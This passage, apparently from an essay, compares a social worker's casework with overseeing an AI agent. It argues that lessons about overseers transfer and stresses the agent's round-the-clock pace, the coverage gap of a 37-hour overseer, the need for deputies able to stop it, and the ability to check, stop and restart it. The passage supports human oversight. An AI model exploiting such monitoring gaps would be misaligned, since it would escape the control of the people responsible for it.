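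Many of the lessons from her first job would still apply, because they concern the people and organisations doing the overseeing, which are much the same in both jobs. She would still need facts from someone other than the agent, enough time to think about them, and the power to act. Her colleagues would still have to check that somebody had taken responsibility for a problem before they stopped worrying about it. The seventh premise is therefore mostly true of lessons about overseers, but often false of lessons about what they oversee.

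Some of the lessons matter more for an AI agent because it works quickly and without breaks. If the named overseer leaves a warning unread on Friday evening, the agent will take another 10,000 actions over the weekend. It works 168 hours a week and she works 37, so she is on duty for 22% of the time. She needs deputies who know what she knows and have the same power to stop it. Social workers should revise their assessments when the facts change, but she may have to start hers again after every update to the agent, however well she knew the old version.

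Other lessons don't apply to AI systems. An agent can't refuse the overseer access, so she doesn't have to win its trust the way social workers must win parents' trust. She can check it every hour, stop it if she suspects a problem, and restart it if she was wrong. An overseer who came from social work might at first be too patient with it.
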